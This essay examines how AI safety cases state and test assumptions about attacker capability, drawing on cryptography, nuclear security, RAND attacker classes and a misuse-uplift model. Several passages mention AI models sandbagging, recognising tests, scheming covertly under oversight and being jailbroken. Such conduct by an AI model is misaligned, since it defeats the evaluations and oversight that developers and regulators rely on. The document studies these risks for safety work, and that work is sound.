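# Assumptions about adversary capability in AI safety cases: how to state them and test them

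## Safety cases and the opponents they assume

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers have since written them for aircraft, cars and health care. Since about 2024, AI companies and governments have been working out how to write them for the most capable AI models, so that a decision to train or deploy a model rests on an argument that others can inspect.

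Many of these arguments depend on an assumed limit on what an opponent can do. The opponent may be a person who wants to misuse the model, or the model itself. If the assumed limit is wrong, the argument can fail even though the developer ran every test honestly and reported every result.

### The parts of a safety case

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, takes its definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. The standard defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe "for a given ...". Because a safety case applies only to a given use and environment, an argument about a model that people can reach only through a company's website does not carry over to the same model once anyone can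 download it.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) put the burden of proof on the developer and say a reviewer should treat the system as unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. They also want the top claim to be about outcomes. In their sketch of a case for a current model, the developer sets out to show that the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million.

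Engineers often draw the argument as a tree. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), sets out one way to do this. The overall claim sits at the top. Below it are sub-claims that, if all true, are enough to establish it, and each branch ends in a piece of evidence such as a test report. Assumptions appear beside the claims that depend on them. The standard defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", meaning that the writer offers no support for it. In the standard's example, an engineer argues that a system is safe because every hazard on a list has been eliminated, and assumes that the list contains every credible hazard. If the list omits one, the argument fails.

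### Accidents and opponents

Most of this tradition concerns accidents. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers have historically kept safety cases separate from security cases, which deal with attackers. An AI safety case often has to do both jobs, and good evidence that a system is safe from accidents can be poor evidence that it is safe from attackers. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham distinguish Murphy's computer, which goes wrong by chance, from Satan's computer, in which a hostile party makes the answers "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

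If chance triggers a fault once in a million uses, that rate is most of what someone worried about accidents needs to know. But an attacker who controls the route to the fault can trigger it every time, as Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*.

An opponent also looks for the fault. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters in which attackers seldom broke the encryption and mostly exploited mistakes in the surrounding design and management. The designers of one prepaid electricity system protected the amount of credit on each token but not the tariff, so a token could keep a meter running almost forever. A test of the encryption alone would not have found this flaw.

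Opponents also adapt, which makes past failure rates an unreliable guide. The US Department of Homeland Security faced this problem in 2006, when it assessed the risk of deliberate attacks with 28 biological agents. It asked experts for the probability of each choice that terrorists might make. The US National Research Council reviewed the assessment in 2008 and called it a fundamental problem to treat terrorists' decisions purely as random variables, as one would a natural disaster. The department's probabilities were based on past events, but terrorists plan ahead and shift tactics towards whatever weakness the defence leaves open. The reviewers wanted the analysis to derive the probability of an attacker's choice instead of relying on an expert's estimate. In one model they proposed, the defender invests in protection, the attacker sees the investment and picks the best response, and the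 defender then reacts with whatever resources the investment made available. They advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected this and several other faults.

Qi and colleagues describe the difference mathematically. Work on accidents tries to minimise the average loss over a fixed distribution of events. Work on attacks is a minimax game: the defender picks the defence *d* that makes the worst available attack *a* do as little damage as possible. With *L* for the loss and *A* for the set of attacks open to the opponent, the defender is looking for

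min over *d* of [ max over *a* in *A* of *L*(*d*, *a*) ]

The result then depends almost entirely on the choice of *A*. If *A* contains every conceivable attack, no defence looks adequate, and if it omits an attack that real opponents can mount, the calculated worst case is too mild. Worst-case reasoning therefore still relies on assumptions about the opponent, which are now made in choosing *A*, and the opponent has an incentive to use attacks outside that set. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) treats an environment that "actively seeks to invalidate the System's assumptions" as the essence of security engineering.

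Such assumptions also go out of date quickly, because attackers can improve while the system stays the same. An ordinary safety case normally stays valid after certification until somebody makes a major change to the system or its use, according to *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020), whereas a security argument has to withstand faster change.

### A person, or the model itself

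A threat model describes who might cause harm (the threat actor), by what route and with what means. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) allow for catastrophes caused by human misuse of an AI system, by the system acting on its own, or by both together.

A developer cannot examine the people who will attack its service in the future, and it does not know how many there will be or what resources they will have. It can examine its model as often as it likes, but the model might recognise a test or underperform on purpose (sandbagging), so the results may be misleading. The same problem applies to the risk reports AI companies now publish on their own models. Harm that involves both opponents tends to fit neither category. Barrett and colleagues (2026), an outside review team, noted in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that Google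 DeepMind's safety framework treats misuse and misalignment as separate risks and does not cover a person and a misaligned model doing harm together.

Two types of argument recur in safety cases. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with no restrictions on it. A red team (people or AI systems assigned to play the opponent) lists strategies for causing the harm and designs tasks that a model would have to master to carry them out. The developer then shows that the model fails those tasks even after being trained to do them.

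In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model may be capable of the harm but claims that the safeguards around it would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it. For this type of argument, the red team searches for ways to cause the harm with the safeguards in place. Clymer and colleagues describe two further types that they expect developers to need as models grow more capable. One relies on the model's reliable good behaviour, and the other on the judgement of trusted AI advisers.

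Control arguments usually include a conservative assumption, meaning one chosen so that any error makes the estimated risk too high. Clymer and colleagues have the developer assume that some models and some users will pursue the best strategy available to them. This is conservative about motive but does not specify how good the best strategy is, so the developer relies on the strategies its red team could think of. Inability arguments have the same gap. In the standard structure that Clymer and colleagues give, one premise is that the red team is "sufficiently competitive" with users and AI systems at finding harmful strategies. They concede that this could be hard to justify, since the red team may not think of all the software that users can build around a model.

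Feakins and colleagues make the broader complaint that AI developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because nobody found anything wrong with it. Aircraft, by contrast, are safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout design that reduced the chance of harm, and test flights are only one part of the safety argument. If they are right, AI safety cases depend much more than aircraft safety cases on how well testers searched for flaws, and therefore on the assumption that no real opponent will search better.

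### A safety case in five lines

An adversary-capability assumption is a premise that sets a limit on what an opponent can do, for instance on its skill, money, time, access or tools. An invented case about misuse is enough to show one at work:

1. Top claim: over the next six months, nobody will obtain seriously harmful help from the model.
2. Setting: the company offers the model only through its own online service, with all safeguards running.
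3. Sub-claim: the safeguards stop any attacker who is no more capable than the company's red team.
4. Evidence: ten specialists spent a month trying to obtain such help, and all of them failed.
5. Adversary-capability assumption: no attacker in those six months will be more capable than the red team.

According to line 5, every attacker is at or below the red team's level. According to line 3, the safeguards stop every attacker at or below that level. So the safeguards stop every attacker, and the top claim follows.

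Without line 5, the top claim no longer follows from the remaining lines. A single attacker with more patience and better funding than the ten specialists could get through, which would make the top claim false while lines 2, 3 and 4 stayed true. Those lines support only the narrower claim that nobody at or below the red team's level will obtain harmful help, which leaves open whether more capable attackers exist. Another month of testing by the same specialists would strengthen line 3 but would not close the gap, because line 5 is about potential attackers and needs evidence about them.

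The step from line 4 to line 3 also has problems. AISI points out that a failed attack counts as evidence only alongside a positive argument that the red team was capable enough and had good reason to try hard. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluators may put less effort into defeating a model's safeguards than its users do collectively. Suppose a thousand attackers, none better than the red team, each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. At the same odds, ten specialists would all fail 99% of the time, so the company's clean result is unsurprising. Line 3 would then have to become a claim about odds, and line 5 would have to limit the number of attackers as well as their skill.

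The more ambitious the top claim, the more certain the developer has to be of its assumption about adversary capability. Suppose the target is at most a one in ten million chance of catastrophe per year, as in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, and the developer is 99% sure the assumption is true. The 1% chance that it is false uses up all of the allowed risk unless the yearly chance of catastrophe in that case is below one in a hundred thousand.

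### Hidden, untestable and testable assumptions

A hidden assumption is one that the conclusion needs but nobody has written down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded assessment of companies' safety policies, gives one developer 50% on this criterion because its framework acknowledges that safety cases need many assumptions but does not state them. Elsewhere, the assessment suggests what a company relying on automated monitoring might have to write down, including the expertise of its red team and the absence of collusion between the monitor and the model it watches. Running the deletion exercise backwards is a decent way to find such gaps. This means trying to describe a world in which everything written down holds but the top claim fails, then asking what was supposed to rule that world out.

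An assumption can be stated clearly and still be untestable, because no observation could count against it. "No realistic attacker will defeat the safeguards" is untestable because the developer can always decide afterwards that a successful attacker was not realistic. This does little harm when the assumption is conservative. A developer who assumes that every attacker knows exactly how the safeguards work may never find out whether that is true, but if it is false, the real risk is lower than the estimate. But a developer who assumes a limit on the attacker's ability will underestimate the risk if that limit is too low.

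In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. One premise was that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which the company inferred that a model under comparable oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so. The argument is labelled "inability", but this premise depends on oversight, which makes it partly a control argument. Barrett and colleagues found no worked examples or formal threat modelling behind the premise and judged it "an intuitive analogy". The premise was also nearly untestable as published, because the case did not define severe harm or make clear whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or the whole of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees.

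The reviewers therefore set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident, which let them look for counter-examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Their other main example, the trading firm Knight Capital, lost over $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012, which falls short of their billion-dollar threshold. Both events were accidents, which if anything strengthens the reviewers' case, since people working under ordinary controls did the damage without having to hide anything. DeepMind could reply that its own oversight is stricter than CrowdStrike's was, but it would then have to describe that oversight, which would let outsiders check the premise.

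An assumption is stated and testable when it specifies a limit and an observation that would show the limit is wrong. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues nearly meets this standard. Its developer allows a margin for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software built around the model, and for additional training that uses over 10% of the original training run's computing power. Once progress exceeds those margins, the developer has to prepare a new safety case. Eight months after release, someone can rerun the evaluations with the best public tools to see whether the margin for tools still holds. The margin for extra training is harder to check, at least for a model that outsiders can download, because a group that retrains the model in private has no reason to report how much computing power it used.

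## Writing an assumption about an opponent so that evidence can refute it

"Novices cannot defeat our safeguards" combines an explicit claim that people with little skill will fail against the safeguards with an unstated claim that nobody more skilled will try. A company cannot test either claim until it describes the opponent in enough detail for someone else to know whom to recruit for a test, what to give them and when to end it.

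### The fields

A description that detailed has to cover ten things:

- who the opponent is: a member of the public, a criminal group, an employee, a state or an AI model
- skill, in terms a recruiter could check, such as training or past work
- money
- time, both in hours of work and in weeks from start to finish
- access: a public chat service, an employee's account, or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
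- knowledge of the defence
- tools, including other AI models
- number of attempts, by each attacker and by all of them together
- cooperation with others, including hired help
- the date on which the limit expires

The writer then adds an observation that would show the limit is wrong, and chooses it before anyone goes looking.

The fields affect one another. An attacker with money can hire skill, so a limit on skill barely constrains the attacker unless the writer also limits money or cooperation. A sensible convention is to read a blank field as "no limit". A writer who leaves out money then assumes an attacker with unlimited money, which is conservative, and needs to give a figure only if the argument fails without one.

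### How cryptographers describe an attacker

Cryptographers have long done this. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, as long as the key stays secret. A company that follows Kerckhoffs's principle fills in the "knowledge of the defence" field with the most pessimistic entry. It may still keep the details of its safeguards secret, but its safety argument must hold even if attackers discover them.

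Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao similarly specified an attacker's access in 1983. Their attacker can read, block, alter and send any message on the network, and can also take part as an ordinary user. Its one limit is that it cannot decrypt a message without the key. Because the model lists everything the attacker may do, a computer can search through the combinations. What the list includes matters a good deal. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol by which two computers prove their identities to each other, and 17 years later Gavin Lowe found that a dishonest participant could impersonate another. Dolev and Yao's model allows for this attack because its attacker can be a user, but people who had examined the protocol had mostly pictured an outsider interfering with honest users.

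Their model simply assumes that the encryption holds. To justify that, cryptographers need a limit on what an attacker can compute, and they state it with three numbers: the size of the problem *n*, the attacker's running time *t* and the chance of success *ε*. Take factoring, the task of finding the two primes that someone multiplied together to get a large number *N*. The assumption is that for a random *N* made from two *n*-bit primes, every algorithm *A* that runs within time *t* satisfies

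Pr[ *A*(*N*) = (*p*, *q*) with *p* × *q* = *N* ] ≤ *ε*

In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), the cryptographer Moni Naor proposed using public challenges to reveal when an assumption about an opponent is false. A challenge is a puzzle that somebody can solve if the assumption is false, with a solution that others can check. Naor classified assumptions by how much work the checking takes.

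- If an assumption is *efficiently falsifiable*, setting the challenge and checking the answer stay cheap even when *ε* is tiny, because the cost depends on the logarithm of 1/*ε*. Factoring is in this class.
- If it is *falsifiable*, the cost may grow with 1/*ε* itself. For an *ε* of one in a million, that means a factor of a million where the logarithm would give about 20.
- If it is *somewhat falsifiable*, the checker may have to run the attacker's own program to see whether it works.
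- Some assumptions fit none of these classes. One that Naor discusses is that any program able to produce a certain pair of numbers must "know" a secret exponent behind them. Given a program that produces such pairs, it is unclear how anyone would show that it lacks the knowledge.

Even the assumption that factoring is hard needs a carefully designed challenge. Suppose that a fraction 2*ε* of the numbers are easy to factor and the rest are hard. The assumption is then false, but if the challenge were one random number, it would almost always be a hard one, and nobody would notice. Naor instead specifies a set of roughly 1/*ε* numbers, in a compact form, and lets the solver win by factoring any one of them. The set probably contains an easy number, so the weakness is likely to show up.

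The best-known public challenges of this kind concern RSA, a widely used encryption system that is secure only if factoring is hard. In 1977 Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* printed a 129-digit number from RSA's inventors, along with an estimate that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers factored it in 1994, using some 1,600 computers connected over the internet. The estimate was based on the methods and machines of 1977, but in effect it did not state the date, tools or level of cooperation to which it applied. From 1991 to 2007 the company RSA Laboratories ran a formal challenge that offered prizes for factoring numbers of increasing size. Anyone can check a solution by multiplying, and the list also provides a measure of attackers' progress. Researchers factored a 250-digit number from it in 2020.

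An unsolved challenge is weaker evidence than a solved one, because it shows only that nobody has announced a solution. An intelligence service that could factor large numbers would have good reason to keep that secret.

### A new attack on named standards

Two 2026 results about lattice cryptography show why precise limits are useful. This kind of cryptography is meant to withstand quantum computers, and it relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions.

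Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The smallest version, HAWK-256, exists as a practice target for attackers. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the expected work to recover its key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. For the larger HAWK-512, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still infeasible. HAWK is no longer a candidate for standardisation. The model needed about 60 hours, so a limit on an attacker's skill and time means little unless it also specifies which AI models the attacker can use.

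The November result was a quantum algorithm, found by Anthropic, for certain problems on *structured* lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption faster. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) bases two standards already in use on such lattices: ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Until then, the best practical attacks had not used the extra structure, so structured lattices were no easier to break with them than unstructured ones, according to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a guide from the security company Trail of Bits. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) criticized the underlying theory because a well-known security proof from 2012 assumes that problems on "ideal lattices" are hard. These lattices are highly structured, and in the blog's view no expert would rely on them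 today.

Anthropic gave the results to several cryptographers on 16 November. Two weeks later the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of specialists, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). According to the assessment, the running time of the new attack grows roughly as *n* to the power log *n*, where *n* is the size of each structured component. That is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected, so making *n* larger adds far less security against quantum computers than they had believed.

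The panel then checked whether the improvement applies to the standards as written. It does not carry over directly, because ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* fixed at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding more components. Even on assumptions that favoured the attacker, the panel estimated that 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of either standard. Against these standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the older ones, which were already impractical.

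So the general belief that structure gives an attacker no advantage turned out to be false, at least for quantum attackers and very large *n*, but the narrower claim that nobody can feasibly break ML-KEM at its published sizes was not refuted. If the standard's defenders had claimed only that "lattice cryptography is secure", the experts would have had nothing definite to check.

The verdict applies to the attack as it stood in November. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon and recommends the highest security level that each application can support, along with systems in which a broken scheme can be replaced quickly. On 1 December, Ryan thought NIST would need weeks or months to work out the implications. Two days later, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards, though it also called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography and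 a reassessment of its projections. CIRG also asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort each attempt took.

None of this works for findings that stay private. On 2 December, US cybersecurity officials said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use, the news site The Record reported (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". There may be good reasons for this secrecy, but it prevents outsiders from telling which assumptions have failed.

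### The attacker a nuclear plant has to withstand

Nuclear regulators can't rely on mathematics as much as cryptographers can, because they have to describe armed people. Since the late 1970s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept a *design basis threat*, a written description of the attack that each plant must be able to withstand.

The public version, under *Purpose and scope* in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, covers many of the fields above. It assumes attackers who have military training, are willing to die, and know enough about the plant to pick out the equipment that matters. They may have active help from an insider and may come as several groups through several entrances. It also includes vehicle bombs, by land or water, and cyber attacks. The number of attackers and the size of the bombs appear only in a restricted version that plants and inspectors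 can see, so the people who run the tests have a definite limit to work with. The required confidence is vaguer. A Federal Register notice (2007) uses "high assurance" and the NRC's latest annual report uses "reasonable assurance", and neither phrase specifies a probability.

The NRC stages mock attacks to test plants against the description. It has run them regularly since 1991, according to NRC's *Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, and a 2005 law made them compulsory at least once every three years. Inspectors first walk the site and rehearse attacks on a model of it. They then write scenarios that target the weak points they found, with help from active-duty special-operations personnel. A mock adversary force carries out the scenarios with simulated weapons and tries to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. A separate shift of guards protects the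 plant during the exercise.

In 2025 the NRC ran 33 of these exercises at 18 inspections, including one at a fuel facility. The defence was effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. "Marginal" means that the guards prevented the loss of a complete set of vital equipment, but only after the attackers had reached part of it. The defence has been ineffective in eight exercises since 2018, and the NRC gave all the resulting findings its lowest grade of significance. The NRC calls the exercises the most realistic evaluation short of an actual attack. After 2028 it plans to observe a single exercise that the plant conducts itself, which would give the defenders more influence over the test.

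These results are useful for assessing guards and fences, but the mock attackers have only the abilities that the design basis threat gives them, so even a perfect record would not show that real attackers stay within those limits. In the previous section's five-line safety case, the exercises provide evidence for line 3 (the safeguards stop anyone up to a given level) but no evidence about line 5 (nobody will exceed that level).

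The NRC relies on intelligence for line 5, and its handling of this intelligence drew heavy criticism after it rewrote the description in 2003. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the process in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006). NRC analysts had set the number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They reasoned that a larger group would be more likely to be detected, and that several cells working together, as on 11 September 2001, would not necessarily choose the same plant. Intelligence officials had no evidence against this reasoning but stressed how little anyone knew.

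The analysts also sent their draft to the nuclear industry. Its trade association objected to the size of the vehicle bomb and to several weapons. It said that defending against one of those weapons would cost $1 million to $7 million per site, plus up to $2 million a year. The next draft reduced the bomb to the size the association had proposed and included fewer weapons. The commissioners then removed two more weapons that the analysts thought attackers could plausibly use. The Department of Energy drew on similar intelligence about terrorist groups for comparable sites, but kept weapons in its own description that the NRC left out.

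NRC officials denied that the objections had driven the changes and pointed to further analysis of the intelligence. Some evidence supports them, since the analysts kept the violent insider in the draft even though the industry called it too expensive. GAO said only that the process "created the appearance" of industry influence. Danielle Brian, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, told a House subcommittee that the influence was real and inappropriate. GAO later reported that the NRC no longer let its threat analysts collect industry feedback before giving senior management an initial assessment.

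GAO's other, more fundamental complaint was that the commissioners had cut the list according to what a private guard force could reasonably defend against, without any written criteria for "reasonable". A regulator may well decide that the government is responsible for stopping some attackers. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, did so in 1967, when it excused plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States", with a possible Cuban attack on a Florida plant in mind. But giving the government that responsibility doesn't make those attackers less likely to come. Likewise, if an AI company leaves hostile states out of its threat model because it cannot afford to stop them, its safety case still has to show who else will stop them or include the risk that they attack.

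### What AI rules and frameworks ask for

The closest AI counterpart to the design basis threat comes from RAND, a US research organisation. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts potential thieves into five classes by the size of the operation they can mount:

| Attacker class | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 1 | several days | $1,000 |
| Professional opportunists | 1 | several weeks | $10,000 |
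| Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 | several months | $1 million |
| Leading state institutions, standard operations | 100 | a year | $10 million |
| Top state institutions, top-priority operations | 1,000 | years | $1 billion |

RAND pairs each class with a security level that should probably stop it. A company that claims the third level is therefore making a claim that a hired team of ten professionals with $1 million could try to disprove. The classes also cover skill and prior access, but they have no expiry date and measure effort in people. If an AI model can do in 60 hours what once took specialists months, ten people with $1 million are a stronger opponent than they were in 2024.

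The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show compliance with the AI Act, requires signatories to set a security goal that names the threat actors their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Signatories must also take account of their models' current and expected capabilities. They therefore have to identify the opponent, but they do not have to specify its budget, team size or number of attempts, so two companies can name the same threat actors and prepare for very different attacks.

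OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the EU code, goes further on some fields. It defines novices as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" and measures a model's help to them against the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year keeps the baseline from changing as AI models become ordinary tools. OpenAI also commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk may no longer hold. These conditions come close to being refuting observations, provided they are specific enough for someone to notice when they occur.

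### Rewriting "novices cannot defeat our safeguards"

Suppose a company offers a model through a public chat service and wants to rely on this sentence. "Defeat" needs a definition before anything else, or the company can later decide that a success did not count. Here it means obtaining answers that three outside specialists, using a scoring guide fixed in advance, grade as seriously harmful help. The fields might then look like this:

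| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Opponent | an adult member of the public with no link to the company |
| Skill | one or two university courses in the relevant science; no paid work in it or in AI security |
| Money | $500 |
| Time | 40 hours over four weeks |
| Access | ordinary user accounts |
| Knowledge of the defence | everything publicly available about the safeguards |
| Tools | any software or AI model on public sale or free to download |
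| Attempts | no limit within the 40 hours; up to 10,000 such people in total |
| Cooperation | may read public forums; no team and no hired help |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027 |

The company has to replace "cannot" with a rate, because no test can show that something never happens. It writes that at most one in 1,000 people within these limits will succeed. It then recruits 300 people who fit the description and declares in advance that two or more successes will refute the assumption. If the true rate were one in 1,000, two or more would succeed only about 4% of the time, so that result would be hard to attribute to chance. If the true rate were one in 100, the test would refute the assumption about 80% of the time.

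If none of 300 recruits succeeds, the true success rate could still be almost one in 100. Lowering that bound to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 recruits without a single success. This is a harder form of Naor's problem of the rare weakness. The only way to check is to run the attackers, and the number needed grows with 1/*ε*. Nobody has a trick for people like the one that works for factoring.

The "attempts" field is harder to handle. If 10,000 novices try and one in 1,000 succeeds, the company should expect ten successes even though its assumption is true. To be 95% sure that none of the 10,000 succeeds, it needs a success rate of about one in 200,000, and showing that by testing alone would require roughly 600,000 recruits. The company would do better to claim less, or to add safeguards that detect a success soon enough to limit the harm.

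The safety case also assumes, without saying so, that only novices will attack. A testable version of this claim is that nobody who exceeds these limits will try to get seriously harmful help from the service before 30 June 2027. One confirmed attempt by a paid team or a working specialist would refute it, and the company could look for such attempts among the accounts it bans. For a service open to the public, the claim is probably false from the first day. In that case, the company needs a second set of entries for more capable attackers and a separate test to go with it.

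## Human attackers in misuse safety cases

Suppose a company has tested its claim about novices and is confident that at most one in 1,000 of them can defeat its safeguards. Whether the model is safe enough to release also depends on how many people try, how long they keep trying and what they could have done without the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could combine these quantities into one estimate of risk.

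The hypothetical developer offers an AI assistant through its own service. Tests have shown that without safeguards the assistant could give real help with some kind of large-scale harm, so the developer cannot make an inability argument. It must instead show that the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

### A lone wolf with less than $30,000

The opponent is a "novice", which the paper defines as an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It also uses the term "lone wolf". An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

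This definition fills in several of the ten fields from the previous section but leaves others incomplete. A recruiter could not tell from "little to no experience" whether a second-year biology student qualifies. The opponent works alone, but the red team may use crowd-work platforms and black markets because a real novice could, so some hired help is evidently allowed. The definition has no expiry date. Time and number of attempts appear later as estimates.

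The safety case then makes four main claims:

- **C0:** the assistant does not raise the risk of a certain class of harm above a threshold *T*, which could be a number of expected deaths per year.
- **C1:** the only way it could do so is by helping novices along one particular route to that harm.
- **C2:** as long as the safeguards and the developer's policies hold, help along that route will not raise the risk above *T*.
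- **C3:** the safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the model is deployed.

C0 follows if the other three are true. Most of the paper is about C2, which the developer supports by testing the safeguards continuously, forecasting the risk a month ahead and fixing any problem within that month.

C1 and C3 get much less support, although both depend on what attackers can do. The evidence for C1 is experts' interpretation of capability tests. For C3, the developer cites its own commitments and adds that no outsider seems likely to be "motivated and capable of removing safeguards". This last claim covers the thieves in RAND's table, because anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers. A real developer would need a separate security argument to support it.

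### Measuring what the safeguards cost an attacker

To support C2, experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the route to harm. Red-team members then try to get the assistant to fulfil them. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). This produces an *evasion-cost curve* for each tester, which relates the time spent getting past the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

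The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend most of their time replacing them. In the main test, testers are told when they would have been banned and take a time penalty instead. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to regain access after a ban. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates them. If the testers are worse at this than real attackers, all the later numbers will be too low.

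Two more inputs describe the novices. A *time-cost curve* gives the probability that an attempt succeeds if the novice works on it for a given time. A *willingness-to-pay distribution* describes how long novices are willing to work before they give up.

### The uplift formula

Let *a* be the expected number of attempts per year and *D* the expected damage from a success. Let *f*(*t*) be the willingness-to-pay distribution, and *p*(*t*) the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*. The time-cost curve takes three forms: "none" for a world without the assistant, "pre" for the assistant without safeguards and "post" for the assistant with them. The uplift *U* is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk that existed anyway:

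*U* = *R*(post) − *R*(none)

*R*(post) = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t* | post) *f*(*t*) d*t*

*R*(none) = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t* | none) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integrals run from zero to infinity. They average the chance of success over novices with different amounts of patience.

The last line corrects what is almost certainly a misprint in the paper's equation 2, which has the "pre" curve in place of "none". The text defines *R*(none) as the risk with no assistant deployed, and it also defines a no-assistant curve, but the printed equations never use that curve. Safeguards only slow attackers down, so the protected assistant is never more dangerous than the unprotected one. The printed formula could therefore never give a positive uplift, and every model would pass however weak its safeguards were.

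The developer gets the "post" curve by shifting the "pre" curve. If a novice makes *Q* requests per week to the unprotected assistant, then *r* requests take *r*/*Q* weeks. With *E*(*r*) for the extra time needed to get *r* answers past the safeguards, the shift is

*p*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) | post) = *p*(*r*/*Q* | pre)

A novice who needs 120 answers and gets ten a week would finish in 12 weeks without safeguards. If safeguards add 20 weeks, the novice would need 32 weeks to reach the same chance of success.

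### Six modelling assumptions

The calculation relies on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say that some of them are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative.

| Assumption | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| 1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on the attempt | the attacker |
| 2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time | the attackers as a group |
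| 3. Each attempt is independent of the others | the attackers as a group |
| 4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | the assistant |
| 5. Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, but take longer | the attacker |
| 6. Novices want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more | the attacker |

Five of the six assumptions concern the attacker. The fifth looks fragile, because someone who cannot get one question answered may change plans. The red team can fulfil the requests in any order, starting with the easiest, which partly addresses this problem but does not account for an attacker who switches to a plan that the experts never wrote requests for.

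The fourth assumption is mainly about the assistant, and it is narrower than at least one developer's description of real abuse. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) considers uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth. An assistant that let attackers do more damage in the same number of weeks would raise *D*, which the formula holds constant.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten novices a year make an attempt. Their patience follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 weeks, so the share still working after *w* weeks is e^(−*w*/10). Only novices who finish can succeed, and each of them has a 5% chance. Finishing takes 40 weeks without the assistant and 12 with an unprotected one. The example counts successes instead of damage, and the developer's limit is an uplift of 0.03 successes per year.

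Without the assistant, e^(−4), or 1.8%, of novices last the full 40 weeks. The expected number of successes is 10 × 0.018 × 0.05, or about 0.009 a year. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Situation | Weeks to finish | Novices who last that long | Successes per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 40 | 1.8% | 0.009 | none |
| Safeguards add 20 weeks | 32 | 4.1% | 0.020 | 0.011 |
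| Safeguards add 10 weeks | 22 | 11.1% | 0.055 | 0.046 |
| Freely shared jailbreak | 12 | 30.1% | 0.151 | 0.141 |

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. If a jailbreak circulates freely and works on all such requests, the model is in effect unprotected.

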